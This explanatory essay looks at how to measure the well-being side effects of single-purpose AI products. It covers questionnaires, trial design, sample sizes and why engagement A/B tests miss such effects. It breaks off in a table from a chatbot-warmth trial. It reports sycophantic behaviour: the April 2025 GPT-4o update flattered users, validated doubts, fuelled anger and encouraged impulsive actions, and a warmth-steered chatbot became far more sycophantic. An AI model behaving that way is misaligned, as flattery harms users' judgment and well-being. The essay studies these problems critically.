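# Measuring how single-purpose AI products affect users' overall well-being

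## What a well-being spillover is and how it is measured

A single-purpose AI product does one defined job, such as tutoring, coding, writing clinical notes or keeping someone company. The people who build and buy it mostly judge it by how well it does that job. Using it every day may also change how lonely, connected or satisfied a person is, and psychologists, economists and computer scientists have begun to measure such side effects. Most of their strong evidence concerns general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and companion chatbots, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. The concepts and most of the questionnaires predate all these products and apply just as well to single-purpose ones.

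Suppose a company sells a homework-help app to secondary schools, and grades rise. Before the app, a pupil stuck on a maths problem would message two classmates, and they usually ended up chatting about other things. Now she asks the app and finishes sooner, and by spring hardly anyone in the class messages classmates about homework.

The number that a product team tries to improve is its target metric: grades in this case, and elsewhere tasks completed, ratings, sessions or retention. A well-being spillover is a change in a user's overall well-being that the product causes and that lies outside the target metric. If the pupil is lonelier in spring because those exchanges stopped, that is a spillover. If she is happier because she no longer dreads maths, that is one too. (Economists often use "spillover" for effects on other people. Here the word refers to the user's own life, though the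 classmates will matter again further down.)

The causal part of that definition is hard to test because it requires a counterfactual, the same pupil's life over the same months without the app, which nobody can observe. Comparing her loneliness now with her loneliness last September doesn't isolate the app's effect, because exams, new friendships and winter all came in between. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT daily. Loneliness fell slightly, but since no group went without a chatbot, the researchers say that holidays or the season could explain the fall. Comparing users with non-users is no better, since the pupils who take to a homework app may be the ones who already had nobody to message.

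### How a narrow product reaches the rest of life

The pupil spends perhaps half an hour a day with the app, so an effect on her life as a whole has to travel by some route. Five are plausible:

- Displaced contact: the user turns to the product where she would have turned to a person.
- Freed time: the job takes less time, and the effect depends on what she does with the rest.
- Changed expectations of other people: a tool that answers at once, at any hour, may make friends and teachers seem slow or costly to ask.
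- Changed competence or motivation: she gets better at something or stops practising it, and may come to care about it more or less.
- Sleep: late-night use cuts into it, or finishing early brings bedtime forward.

*All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (Hou, Man and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest real counterpart to the homework app. It reports interviews with 17 computing students at seven North American universities. Thirteen said that asking other students for help now involved generative AI, and eleven had noticed effects on their community, such as more isolation. One student who had never used the tools still got code from ChatGPT when she asked her friends questions. Another said her class still had its online chat group but almost nobody wrote in it. Some comments also suggest that expectations had changed. One student said you have to read a person's tone and judge whether they are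 in a rush, while ChatGPT does not even require politeness. Another found help from friends more comforting but no longer asked them when ChatGPT could solve the problem. The interviewers asked directly about social changes, which probably brought some of them to mind, and Hou and colleagues describe the reports as anecdotal and uncorroborated.

Teachers report similar effects, with similar gaps in the evidence. In *To Police or to Guide* (2026), computer science instructors described fewer requests for help and less interaction among students, and thought that some students avoided staff because they were ashamed of using AI. The researchers concede that it is hard to attribute this isolation to AI. The instructors in *Understanding Computing Instructors' Perceptions of Student Sense of Belonging* (2026) linked lower in-person participation to both AI support and the after-effects of COVID-19.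 However, high-school students in the survey *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) ranked friends and classmates as their first source of help, and the rise of generative AI as a source seemed to have levelled off since 2023–24. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that study tools displace contact with other people, but the stronger tests of this come from experiments in which people stop using a product.

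*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) tested effects on competence in a randomised experiment. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI, then took tests without it immediately afterwards and a week later. Access to AI raised scores, and a smaller gain remained after a week. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who let it write for them. The researchers assigned access but not how students used the AI, so this contrast may partly reflect differences between the students who chose each approach. Students with AI also spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, and reported enjoying the learning more. This is a benign use of freed time, but the session was proctored and timed, so students could not spend that time outside the task.

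AI can raise or lower a user's motivation. Hou and colleagues interviewed a student who had taught himself to program but lost interest because AI did it so well. Another student spent fewer evenings stuck and programmed more because he liked it. These effects would cancel out in an average across the two students.

Both halves of the homework-app story look weaker in a larger dataset. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses records on 138,386 students from 2016 to 2025. It compares courses that graded mostly work students could have AI do unobserved with courses that relied on closed-book exams and similar assessments, before and after ChatGPT's release. The study found no robust effect on grades and could rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 points on a 4-point scale. Students' ratings of their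 own understanding and interest didn't fall either. But those ratings come from course evaluations, which don't cover the rest of students' lives. A student who understands the material and finds it interesting may still eat lunch alone every day, and researchers would have to ask about that separately.

### The main measures

Momentary affect is how pleasant and how calm or stirred up a person feels right now. Life satisfaction is a person's considered judgment of their life as a whole. Psychological need satisfaction comes from self-determination theory, an account of motivation by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, and covers whether people feel that they act by their own choice, are capable, and are close to others. It may be the most informative measure for tutors and coding tools, because feeling capable is closely related to what those products change. Loneliness is the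 feeling of lacking connection. Social connectedness is closer to a count of the people someone sees, confides in or could call on. On symptom scales, people report signs of depression and anxiety.

Five short questionnaires cover much of this ground.

| Scale | Measures | Sample item | Scoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA loneliness, 8 items | Loneliness | "I feel left out" | 1 (never) to 4 (often) | 8–32, higher is lonelier |
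| Lubben-6 | Social connectedness | Number of friends seen or heard from recently | 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more) | 0–30, higher is more connected |
| WHO-5 | General well-being, past two weeks | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time) | 0–25, often multiplied by 4 to give 0–100, higher is better |
| PHQ-4 (also PHQ/GAD-4) | Depression and anxiety, past two weeks | "Feeling nervous, anxious or on edge" | 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day) | 0–12, higher is worse |
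| Satisfaction With Life Scale | Life satisfaction | "I am satisfied with my life" | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | 5–35, higher is better |

The UCLA scale also exists in a 20-item version that runs from 20 to 80, so a "UCLA score of 24" could mean very lonely or hardly lonely, depending on the version. Some researchers, including Fang and colleagues, report the average per item instead of the total. Fang and colleagues also asked about contact in the past week, whereas the standard Lubben questionnaire asks about the past month.

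The table doesn't include sleep, which researchers often measure indirectly. On the scale of problematic chatbot use in the same trial, people agree or disagree that they lose sleep through excessive use. To answer, users have to work out for themselves what caused the lost sleep. Asking everyone in both groups of a trial how many hours they slept, without mentioning the chatbot, would give better evidence.

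One measure can change while another does not. Two of the six Lubben questions ask about recent contact, and the other four ask about people one could confide in or turn to for help. A pupil who stops messaging classmates about homework might change her answer to only one of the six. She might not feel lonelier if the messages were a chore or she sees the same people at football. Her life satisfaction might rise with her marks. A pupil with almost no symptoms of anxiety cannot show much improvement on the PHQ-4, because her score is already near zero.

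In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had tuned it to be warmer or cooler towards the user. People who got the warmer versions left a conversation in a better mood, by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. But at the end of the month the two groups did not differ discernibly in emotional or social health, which a study that measured only mood after each chat would have missed.

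The same researchers pooled the 23 items of the UCLA, Lubben, WHO-5 and PHQ/GAD scales and found two clusters of items that rise and fall together. Items on well-being, depression and anxiety fell mostly into one, which they call emotional health, and items on loneliness and connectedness into the other, social health. The correlation between the clusters was 0.39, so either one accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other, and a score on one is a poor guide to the other. Pooling also lowers the risk of false alarms because there are fewer scores to test. Testing six independent scales, each at the usual 5% level, gives about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed.

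### From a difference to an effect

To compare results from scales with different ranges, researchers use the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread. They express an effect in SDs by dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the SD. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness at the start averaged 2.22 on the 1–4 scale with an SD of 0.77, which comes to an SD of about 6 points on the 8–32 total. An effect of 0.1 SD is then about 0.6 of a point, the same average change as if six in ten people moved one answer by one step, say from "rarely" to "sometimes". If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly picked user would be lonelier than a randomly picked non-user 53% of the time, compared with 50% for no effect and 58% for an effect of 0.3 SD. An effect of 0.1 SD would be too small to notice in a single user, but it might still matter a good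 deal across millions.

Randomisation lets researchers estimate what would have happened without the offer of an app, for groups though not for individuals. If a coin toss decides whether each pupil is offered the app or denied it, the two groups will be alike on average in everything that came before, including things nobody thought to measure. A later difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce is therefore caused by the offer.

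The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in outcomes between pupils randomly assigned to be offered the app and those who were not. It measures the effect of the offer, which may differ from the effect of using the app, because some pupils who are offered it will never open it and some in the other group will find it on their own. This is the effect a school needs to know when deciding whether to offer the app. For a pupil wondering what the app would do to her, the complier effect is more relevant. This is the effect on people who use the app if offered it and would not otherwise. It is estimated by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the difference between the groups in the share of pupils who use the app. If 60% of the offered group and 10% of the others use the app, and the offered group is 0.05 SD lonelier, the complier effect is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 SD.

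Dividing by take-up is valid only if the offer has no effect on pupils whose use it doesn't change. *The GPT Surprise* (2024) describes an experiment that gives reason to doubt this. Some students in a very large coding class were offered free access to GPT-4 through a chat window. Engagement with the class fell on average among these students, although it rose in countries with low human development scores. Exam performance rose among adopters. If advertising the tool was enough to make some students think the course mattered less, then part of the fall in engagement occurred among students who never used the tool, and dividing by take-up would wrongly attribute that part to users. The exam result is also less reliable because the exam was optional and the offer may have changed who took it.

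An AI product can also affect people who don't use it. The student who never used ChatGPT was still affected by it when her friends gave her code it had written. This complicates measurement. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns an app to some pupils in a class, and those pupils stop messaging their classmates. The pupils without the app then get fewer messages too, both groups grow lonelier, and the comparison shows no effect. Assigning whole classes avoids much of this problem, but the study then needs more pupils.

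### How many people a study needs

With n people in each group, the difference between two averages, in SD units, has a standard error of √(2/n). That is the typical size of the error due to chance. A result counts as significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of studies, the true effect d has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the line, so 2.80 in all. Setting d = 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

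n per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.3 SD takes about 175 people per group, while detecting one of 0.1 SD takes about 1,570, or nine times as many. A study with 175 people per group would detect a true effect of 0.1 SD only about 15% of the time, so a finding of "no significant difference" would provide almost no evidence about whether a spillover of that size exists.

The easiest way to reduce the number of participants a study needs is to measure everyone's loneliness before it starts. Much of the variation in final loneliness scores comes from differences that already existed at the start, and a regression that includes the starting score accounts for them. If starting and final scores correlate at r, the required number of participants is multiplied by 1 − r².

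| Correlation of starting and final score | n per group for 0.3 SD | n per group for 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline used | 175 | 1,570 |
| 0.5 | 131 | 1,178 |
| 0.7 | 89 | 801 |
| 0.88 | 40 | 355 |

The last row is more realistic than it looks. In the regression by Fang and colleagues, each extra point of loneliness at the start was associated with 0.88 of a point more after four weeks. This figure is a slope, but it is close to the correlation if scores are about equally spread at both times. Over a school year, the correlation would be weaker and the saving smaller. Many people instead subtract the starting score from the final one, which makes worse use of the same data. Compared with using the final score alone, subtraction gains no precision at a correlation of 0.5 and loses precision below that.

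In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, about 730 people on each side of the warm-versus-cool comparison finished the month. Without starting scores, a sample that size could reliably detect a difference of about 0.15 SD. The published margin of error for emotional health, 0.05 SD either way, implies that the trial could detect a difference of about 0.07 SD. Adjusting for starting scores probably accounts for most of the improvement.

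Low take-up does the most to push the required sample size back up. If the offer changes use for only half the pupils, a complier effect of 0.1 SD shrinks to 0.05 SD in the intention-to-treat comparison, and the sample needed without a baseline rises from 1,570 to 6,280 pupils per group. Assigning whole classes also raises it, because classmates resemble each other and each adds less information than an unrelated pupil would. With 25 pupils to a class and a modest correlation of 0.05 between classmates, the original 1,570 grows by a factor of 2.2, to about 3,450 pupils or 138 classes per group.

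A study also has to enrol more people than it needs, because some drop out. In Kirk and colleagues' study, 1,820 of 2,028 participants finished. At that rate, a study would have to enrol about 1,750 people per group to finish with 1,570. In Fang and colleagues' study, 981 of 2,539 finished, a rate that would require enrolling more than 4,000 per group.

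## Why product metrics and short A/B tests miss these effects

Many companies with millions of users routinely run A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare a metric. They can easily put thousands of people in each group. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a consensus paper from a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. Such tests could in principle detect well-being spillovers, because they assign users at random, as a medical trial does. In practice they miss these effects for six reasons, several of which usually apply at once.

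In a hypothetical A/B test, the company behind the homework app tries a chattier version that ends each answer with a follow-up question. After seven days, pupils with the new version have 6% more sessions than pupils with the old one and give its answers better ratings. They are also 0.02 SD lonelier, and the gap would reach 0.10 SD by week 26 if the test continued. A team that saw only the session counts and ratings would launch the new version.

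### Nobody asks about the outcome

The app's software logs sessions and ratings for every pupil at almost no cost, but not loneliness. OpenAI's small A/B tests of new ChatGPT models similarly collect data about the product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), they cover thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

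Adding a loneliness questionnaire would help less than the team might hope. If the SD of session counts is as large as their average, a 6% rise is an effect of 0.06 SD. Detecting it takes about 4,400 pupils per group, whose sessions are logged automatically. Many pupils will ignore a questionnaire, so suppose 1,000 in each group answer. The smallest effect the team could then reliably detect is 2.80 × √(2/1,000), or about 0.125 SD. The true week-one effect of 0.02 SD would be significant only about 7% of the time, barely above the 5% rate of false alarms. Detecting it reliably would take about 39,000 answers per group. The team would most likely report, accurately, 6% more sessions and "no significant effect on loneliness".

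### The test ends too early

By week 26 the effect has grown to 0.10 SD, and the same survey would have about a 61% chance of detecting it. Adjusting for starting scores that correlate at 0.7 with the final ones would raise that chance to about 88%. But few teams wait that long. Sigerson and colleagues put the usual length of a test at three days to three months, and cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most tests lasted two weeks or less. The standard problem in their paper is to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict a change's effect on daily users after six months. They suggest that chatbot makers may face a similar problem when they adjust a model or its instructions.

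Early results can exaggerate a benefit when users try a feature because it is new and later lose interest (a novelty effect). Pinterest's badges at first raised the number of daily users by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. If the homework app's 6% shrank in the same proportion, about 2% would be left. Kirk and colleagues found that chatbots tuned to seek a relationship with the user also lost appeal over time. Early results can also understate a benefit when people dislike a change until they get used to it (a primacy effect). *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) treats both effects as reasons why short tests misrepresent long-run results.

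Other effects start small and build up. Pandora, the music service, varied how many ads listeners heard and found that effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. On social media, a change to how content is ranked takes about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily use. Effects on loneliness may also build slowly, since friendships rarely lapse within a week. Nobody has shown that they build at the same rate as effects on daily use, but if they did, a seven-day test would capture about 15% of the eventual effect.

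### People choose things they would rather not

Pupils may use the new version more without being better off. Economists call inferring what people want from what they choose revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this inference can fail even when a company cares only about its users' welfare. The paper compares the company to a party host whose guest has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping that someone would move it out of reach. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

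In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side, and the forward-looking side's preferences count as what she really wants. She consumes items one after another. In the original these are posts or videos, and in the homework app they would be exchanges with the tutor. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the forward-looking side.
- *W* is the value of whatever she would otherwise do with the time.
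- *q* is the chance, after each item, that she still has something to gain from another.
- *p* is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive side into having one more. The researchers call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. While the user still has something to gain, each item brings her *v* − *W* on balance, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Then she is done, but she can't leave until an item fails to tempt her. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs her *W*. Adding up the phases gives

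expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net benefit is negative, the forward-looking side doesn't open the app. Here are some possible versions of the homework app, with *W* set to 1.

| Version | *v* | *q* | *p* | Exchanges per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stays useful for longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
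| Takes longer to get to the point | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Hard to put down | 2 | 0.8 | 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder to put down | 2 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Hardest to put down | 2 | 0.8 | 9/10 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Three of the new versions lengthen sessions from 5 exchanges to 8. One makes the pupil better off and two make her worse off, but a company that measures only session length can't tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging version isn't the best one for users, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item. The second possibility matters particularly for tutoring, where an app can give five hints when one would have been enough.

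The last two rows also show that making the app more moreish lengthens the pupil's sessions as long as she gets any net benefit from it. A company that maximises session length by changing only the app's moreishness will therefore stop at the point where she gets no net benefit. If it goes slightly further, she quits "cold turkey", and the company sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

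The model is simple, and it favors companies in one respect by assuming that the user correctly predicts how much a session will benefit her. A real pupil may not notice that she is getting lonelier, or may not connect it with her homework app, and then even her considered judgment will be wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on a product and comparing that with how much they actually spend. This would help detect moreishness but would miss harms that users haven't noticed.

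### Each version competes only with the last one

In the homework test, both groups have the app. Suppose the old version makes pupils 0.15 SD lonelier than they would be without the app, and the new version makes them 0.25 SD lonelier. Even a perfect 26-week test would show only the 0.10 SD difference between the versions. If both versions were equally bad, it would show no difference. This is the right comparison for a team choosing between two versions, but a school deciding whether to have the app at all needs a comparison group without it. The four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues also lacked such a group.

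Small changes can also add up. If the company launches ten updates over two years and each makes pupils 0.01 SD lonelier, the total is 0.10 SD. The company would need about 157,000 answers per group to detect the effect of any single update, and after each launch, the next test uses the slightly worse version as its baseline. Keeping a holdout group off the updates for months would reveal their combined effect, but not the effect of the app itself, because that group would still have it.

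### Users affect one another

An ordinary A/B test assumes that what happens to one user doesn't depend on which version other users get. Statisticians call it interference when it does, as with the pupils whose classmates stop messaging them. Suppose that using the homework app makes a pupil 0.05 SD lonelier, and that her classmates' use makes her lonelier still, in proportion to the share of them who use it, reaching another 0.10 SD if they all do. If the company gives the app to a random 20% of pupils, those with it will be 0.07 SD lonelier than before and those without it 0.02 SD lonelier. The test measures the difference between the two groups, which would be 0.05 SD whatever share of pupils got the app. Launching the app for everyone would make them all 0.15 SD lonelier, three times the difference the test measured.

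Interference also affects how much a product seems to be worth to its users. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) measured this for TikTok and Instagram in experiments with US college students. In the team's 2023 working paper, which covers more than 1,000 students, users wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed on it, and $47 to give up Instagram. The researchers then offered to have all participating students at a university deactivate their accounts together if they could recruit two-thirds of the students there. Users were willing to pay an average of $28 for this on TikTok and $10 on Instagram.

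By this measure, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would have been better off if the platform didn't exist. They used it anyway because being the only one to leave would have been worse. When asked why, they most often cited fear of missing out. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, and it doesn't require poor self-control or any mistake by the user. An experiment that takes the product away from one person at a time can't detect it, because everyone else keeps using the product.

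These results measure what students preferred, not how lonely they were. The students also had to imagine a mass deactivation, and on average they thought the Instagram one had about a 45% chance of happening. But the results don't just reflect a general dislike of technology, since the same method gave a large positive value for map apps. A note-taking tool is probably like a map app, because one person's notes make little difference to anyone else. A homework app may be closer to social media. If her classmates have stopped asking each other for help, a pupil who gives up the app has nobody to ask, so she may use it every day while wishing it had never come to her school.

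### Unhappy users drop out of the data

Suppose the chattier version makes one pupil in five 0.5 SD lonelier and has no effect on the others. The average effect is then 0.10 SD. By week 26, half of the affected pupils have deleted the app, but they are still lonelier because their old contacts haven't come back. Of every 100 original pupils, 90 remain, and 10 of those are affected. A survey inside the app would therefore show an average effect of about 0.06 SD, just over half the true average, because it misses the affected pupils who left.

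Departures can also inflate the target metric. If pupils who rarely used the app leave first, the average number of sessions per remaining pupil goes up even if nobody uses it more. Departures can also make the app look harmful when it isn't. If pupils with many friends lose interest first, those who remain will be lonelier on average even if the app has no effect on loneliness.

A careful team can keep pupils who leave in the comparison by counting their later sessions as zero. It can't fill in ratings or questionnaire answers this way, so it has to contact people who no longer use the product. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference* proposes estimating both a change's long-run effect and its effect on the value users will still bring in, so that a version that drives people away gets a worse result. This protects the company's revenue, but it counts the same loss whether a pupil leaves happy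 or lonely.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Several of these problems occurred together when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April 2025 and started a full rollback three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. By the company's account, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

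In its post-mortem, OpenAI traces the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

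Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt "slightly off". OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh these impressions against the positive results. It launched the model on the strength of those results, and later wrote that this was the wrong decision.

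*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one candidate version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

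OpenAI then went back to a version from late March, called GG, which was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The A/B test had presumably compared HH with GG. If so, even a test for sycophancy would have shown only how much more sycophantic HH was than a model that was already sycophantic.

In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This is only part of the explanation, because the problem was already visible right after the launch, when users complained publicly. A longer test with the same metrics might well have favoured HH again.

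OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and improve its A/B experiments. Measuring users' well-being isn't on the list. Engagement remained a goal. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

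OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. People briefed on the decision said this was partly because the company found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain (*Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, Mint, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal). OpenAI staff had credited the same model with big jumps in daily users. Eight US states sued the company in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and build dependency. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

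None of this shows that HH made its users lonelier or less satisfied with their lives, because the tests didn't measure either. But the same problem can arise in the same way in single-purpose products. Any tutor or writing assistant with a thumbs-up button can collect the same kind of data, and a company that trains on it may end up with a tutor that praises weak essays.

### The case for engagement metrics

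A reasonable defence of engagement metrics is that people tend to return to things that benefit them and drop those that don't, so a harmful product should lose users in the long run. An OpenAI spokesperson made this argument to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, saying that when users return, it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

Sigerson and colleagues collect several experiments in which long-run use did penalise a worse product:

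- Facebook cut notifications down to the relevant ones. Time spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.
- YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks and had recovered and moved ahead after three months.
- Facebook removed some of the quality rules from a random group's feed, including those against clickbait. The group was more active by most measures after one month and less active after two years.
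- Bing deliberately made its search results worse. People searched more to get the same task done, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

These reversals also show how badly a short test can mislead, but the workshop participants thought such reversals were rare and that publications overstate them because they are interesting. A Netflix review of 200 A/B tests found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft reported that it couldn't find any experiment in which a significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction.

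In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the version of a product that maximises engagement is close to the best one for users if nothing in the product is very moreish and all of its content is about equally valuable. Note-taking software comes fairly close to meeting these conditions when a doctor pays for it herself, uses it for one task and can cancel at any time. If she keeps paying, the software is probably doing her some good.

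But the 95% figure describes how well one business metric predicts its own later value, not how well it predicts loneliness. It also comes from an established product, and Sigerson and colleagues warn that early values of a metric can be poor predictors when a company launches a new product or radically changes an existing one. The model also implies that, even in the long run, users leave only once the net benefit falls below zero. In the table above, the pupil whose benefit has fallen from 5 to 2 keeps coming back, and for longer.

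Retention is an even weaker safeguard if the product makes the alternatives worse. The model holds *W* fixed, but suppose it falls from 1 to 0.5 because the classmates the pupil used to message have stopped replying. The version that was hardest to put down, which she would previously have avoided, now brings her a net benefit of 3, and she stays for 14 exchanges. In the logs, the app appears to have won her over, even though it hasn't improved and her life has got worse.

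The defence of retention as a measure also assumes that users can leave. A school chooses the homework app and a hospital often chooses the software for clinical notes. Many pupils and doctors will therefore keep using a product they would otherwise drop. Some people also leave because a product has worked. A pupil who finally understands algebra needs less tutoring, and a lonely man who makes friends may stop talking to his companion chatbot. A team that judges its product by retention would count both as failures.

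## Trials that vary how the chatbot behaves

Researchers who don't have to launch a product can fill several of the gaps that A/B tests leave. They can ask people how lonely they are, run the test for a month and pay participants to continue even if they get bored. Three teams have done this with chatbots. They had participants talk to a chatbot for three or four weeks and randomly assigned whether it typed or spoke, how friendly it was, or how readily it agreed.

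A trial that varies how the chatbot behaves isolates the effect of one design choice. But every group has the product, as in an A/B test, so the results can help a company choose a tone for its maths tutor but can't help a school decide whether pupils should have the tutor.

### Voice, topic and time spent

Fang and colleagues, seven at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI, randomly assigned each of 981 participants to one of three modes of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people. To compare the modes, the researchers can pool the kinds of conversation, which gives about 327 people per mode.

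In the October 2025 revision of their paper, they report no significant effect of the assigned conditions. Given how well starting scores predicted final ones, comparing two groups of 327 would reliably detect a difference in loneliness of about 0.10 SD or more. Comparing two single combinations, such as personal conversations by text and personal conversations in an engaging voice, would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.18 SD or more. A large effect of giving ChatGPT a voice is therefore unlikely, but an effect of 0.05 SD could easily have been missed. The non-personal conversations are the closest to what people do with a single-purpose tool, and the trial gives no sign that a month of them leaves people much better or worse off than a month of personal ones.

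Participants were randomly assigned a version of the chatbot but chose how much to talk to it. Those who talked more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This doesn't establish that heavy use harms people, because the amount of use wasn't randomized.

Suppose ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Of 100 participants who start out equally lonely, ten go through a break-up in the second week. They end the month 1 SD lonelier and, with their evenings suddenly empty, all ten are among the 20 heaviest users. The heavy users are then 0.5 SD lonelier on average than everyone else. Adjusting for starting loneliness doesn't remove this difference, because everyone started equally lonely. Fang herself asked in AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* whether loneliness increases use or use increases loneliness. The observational study of ChatGPT users that accompanied the trial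 can't answer this question either. A trial could, by asking a random half of its participants to stop after five minutes a day and the other half to continue for thirty.

Adjusting for usage time can also distort a randomized comparison. An early analysis of the trial linked voice to better emotional well-being among people with equal usage time. The mode was assigned at random, but it may have affected how long people used the chatbot. If voice had no effect on loneliness but added five minutes a day to everyone's use, a person who used voice for ten minutes a day would have used text for only five. Comparing her with someone who used text for ten minutes would compare a moderate user with a heavier and perhaps lonelier one, making voice look protective. Comparing the groups as assigned, without adjusting for usage, avoids this problem.

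AI Frontiers adds that the trial left out people under 18, and that companions built for emotional support may affect their users differently from ChatGPT.

### A measured dose of warmth

The simplest way to make a chatbot friendlier is to add "be friendly" to its instructions. But a user can undo this by asking it to behave differently, and it is hard to say how much friendlier "very friendly" is than "friendly". Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, wanted to set the amount of friendliness precisely, like the dose of a drug.

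A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, layer after layer. The researchers assembled about 16,000 examples that paired two replies to the same message, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that kept its distance. They used these to train another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the model's own numbers at a middle layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant replies more likely. The model's internal state *h* becomes *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is the steering vector and λ is the dose. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At the high end, the chatbot joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, confided in the user and showed an interest in the relationship, while at the low end it was formal and impersonal.

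The researchers first had 297 people rate the different doses. Perceived warmth rose linearly with λ, and the answers stayed coherent. They also simulated users who ask for a change of style halfway through a conversation. Chatbots whose style was set by written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while steered ones shifted by less than a quarter of a point. As a side effect, the model's rate of sycophantic answers on standard tests rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a somewhat wider range than the trial used, so people who got more warmth probably also got more flattery.

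In the main trial, 2,028 people entered and 1,996 had at least one conversation. The researchers assigned each person a dose and a random topic area, either emotional and personal matters or debates about UK policy. They also randomized whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The main comparison is between the two warm doses and the two cool ones, using the average over the month for questions the researchers asked repeatedly.

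| Outcome | Warm minus cool | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is (0–100) | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| How likeable it is (0–100) | +5.44 | 3.42 to 7.46 |
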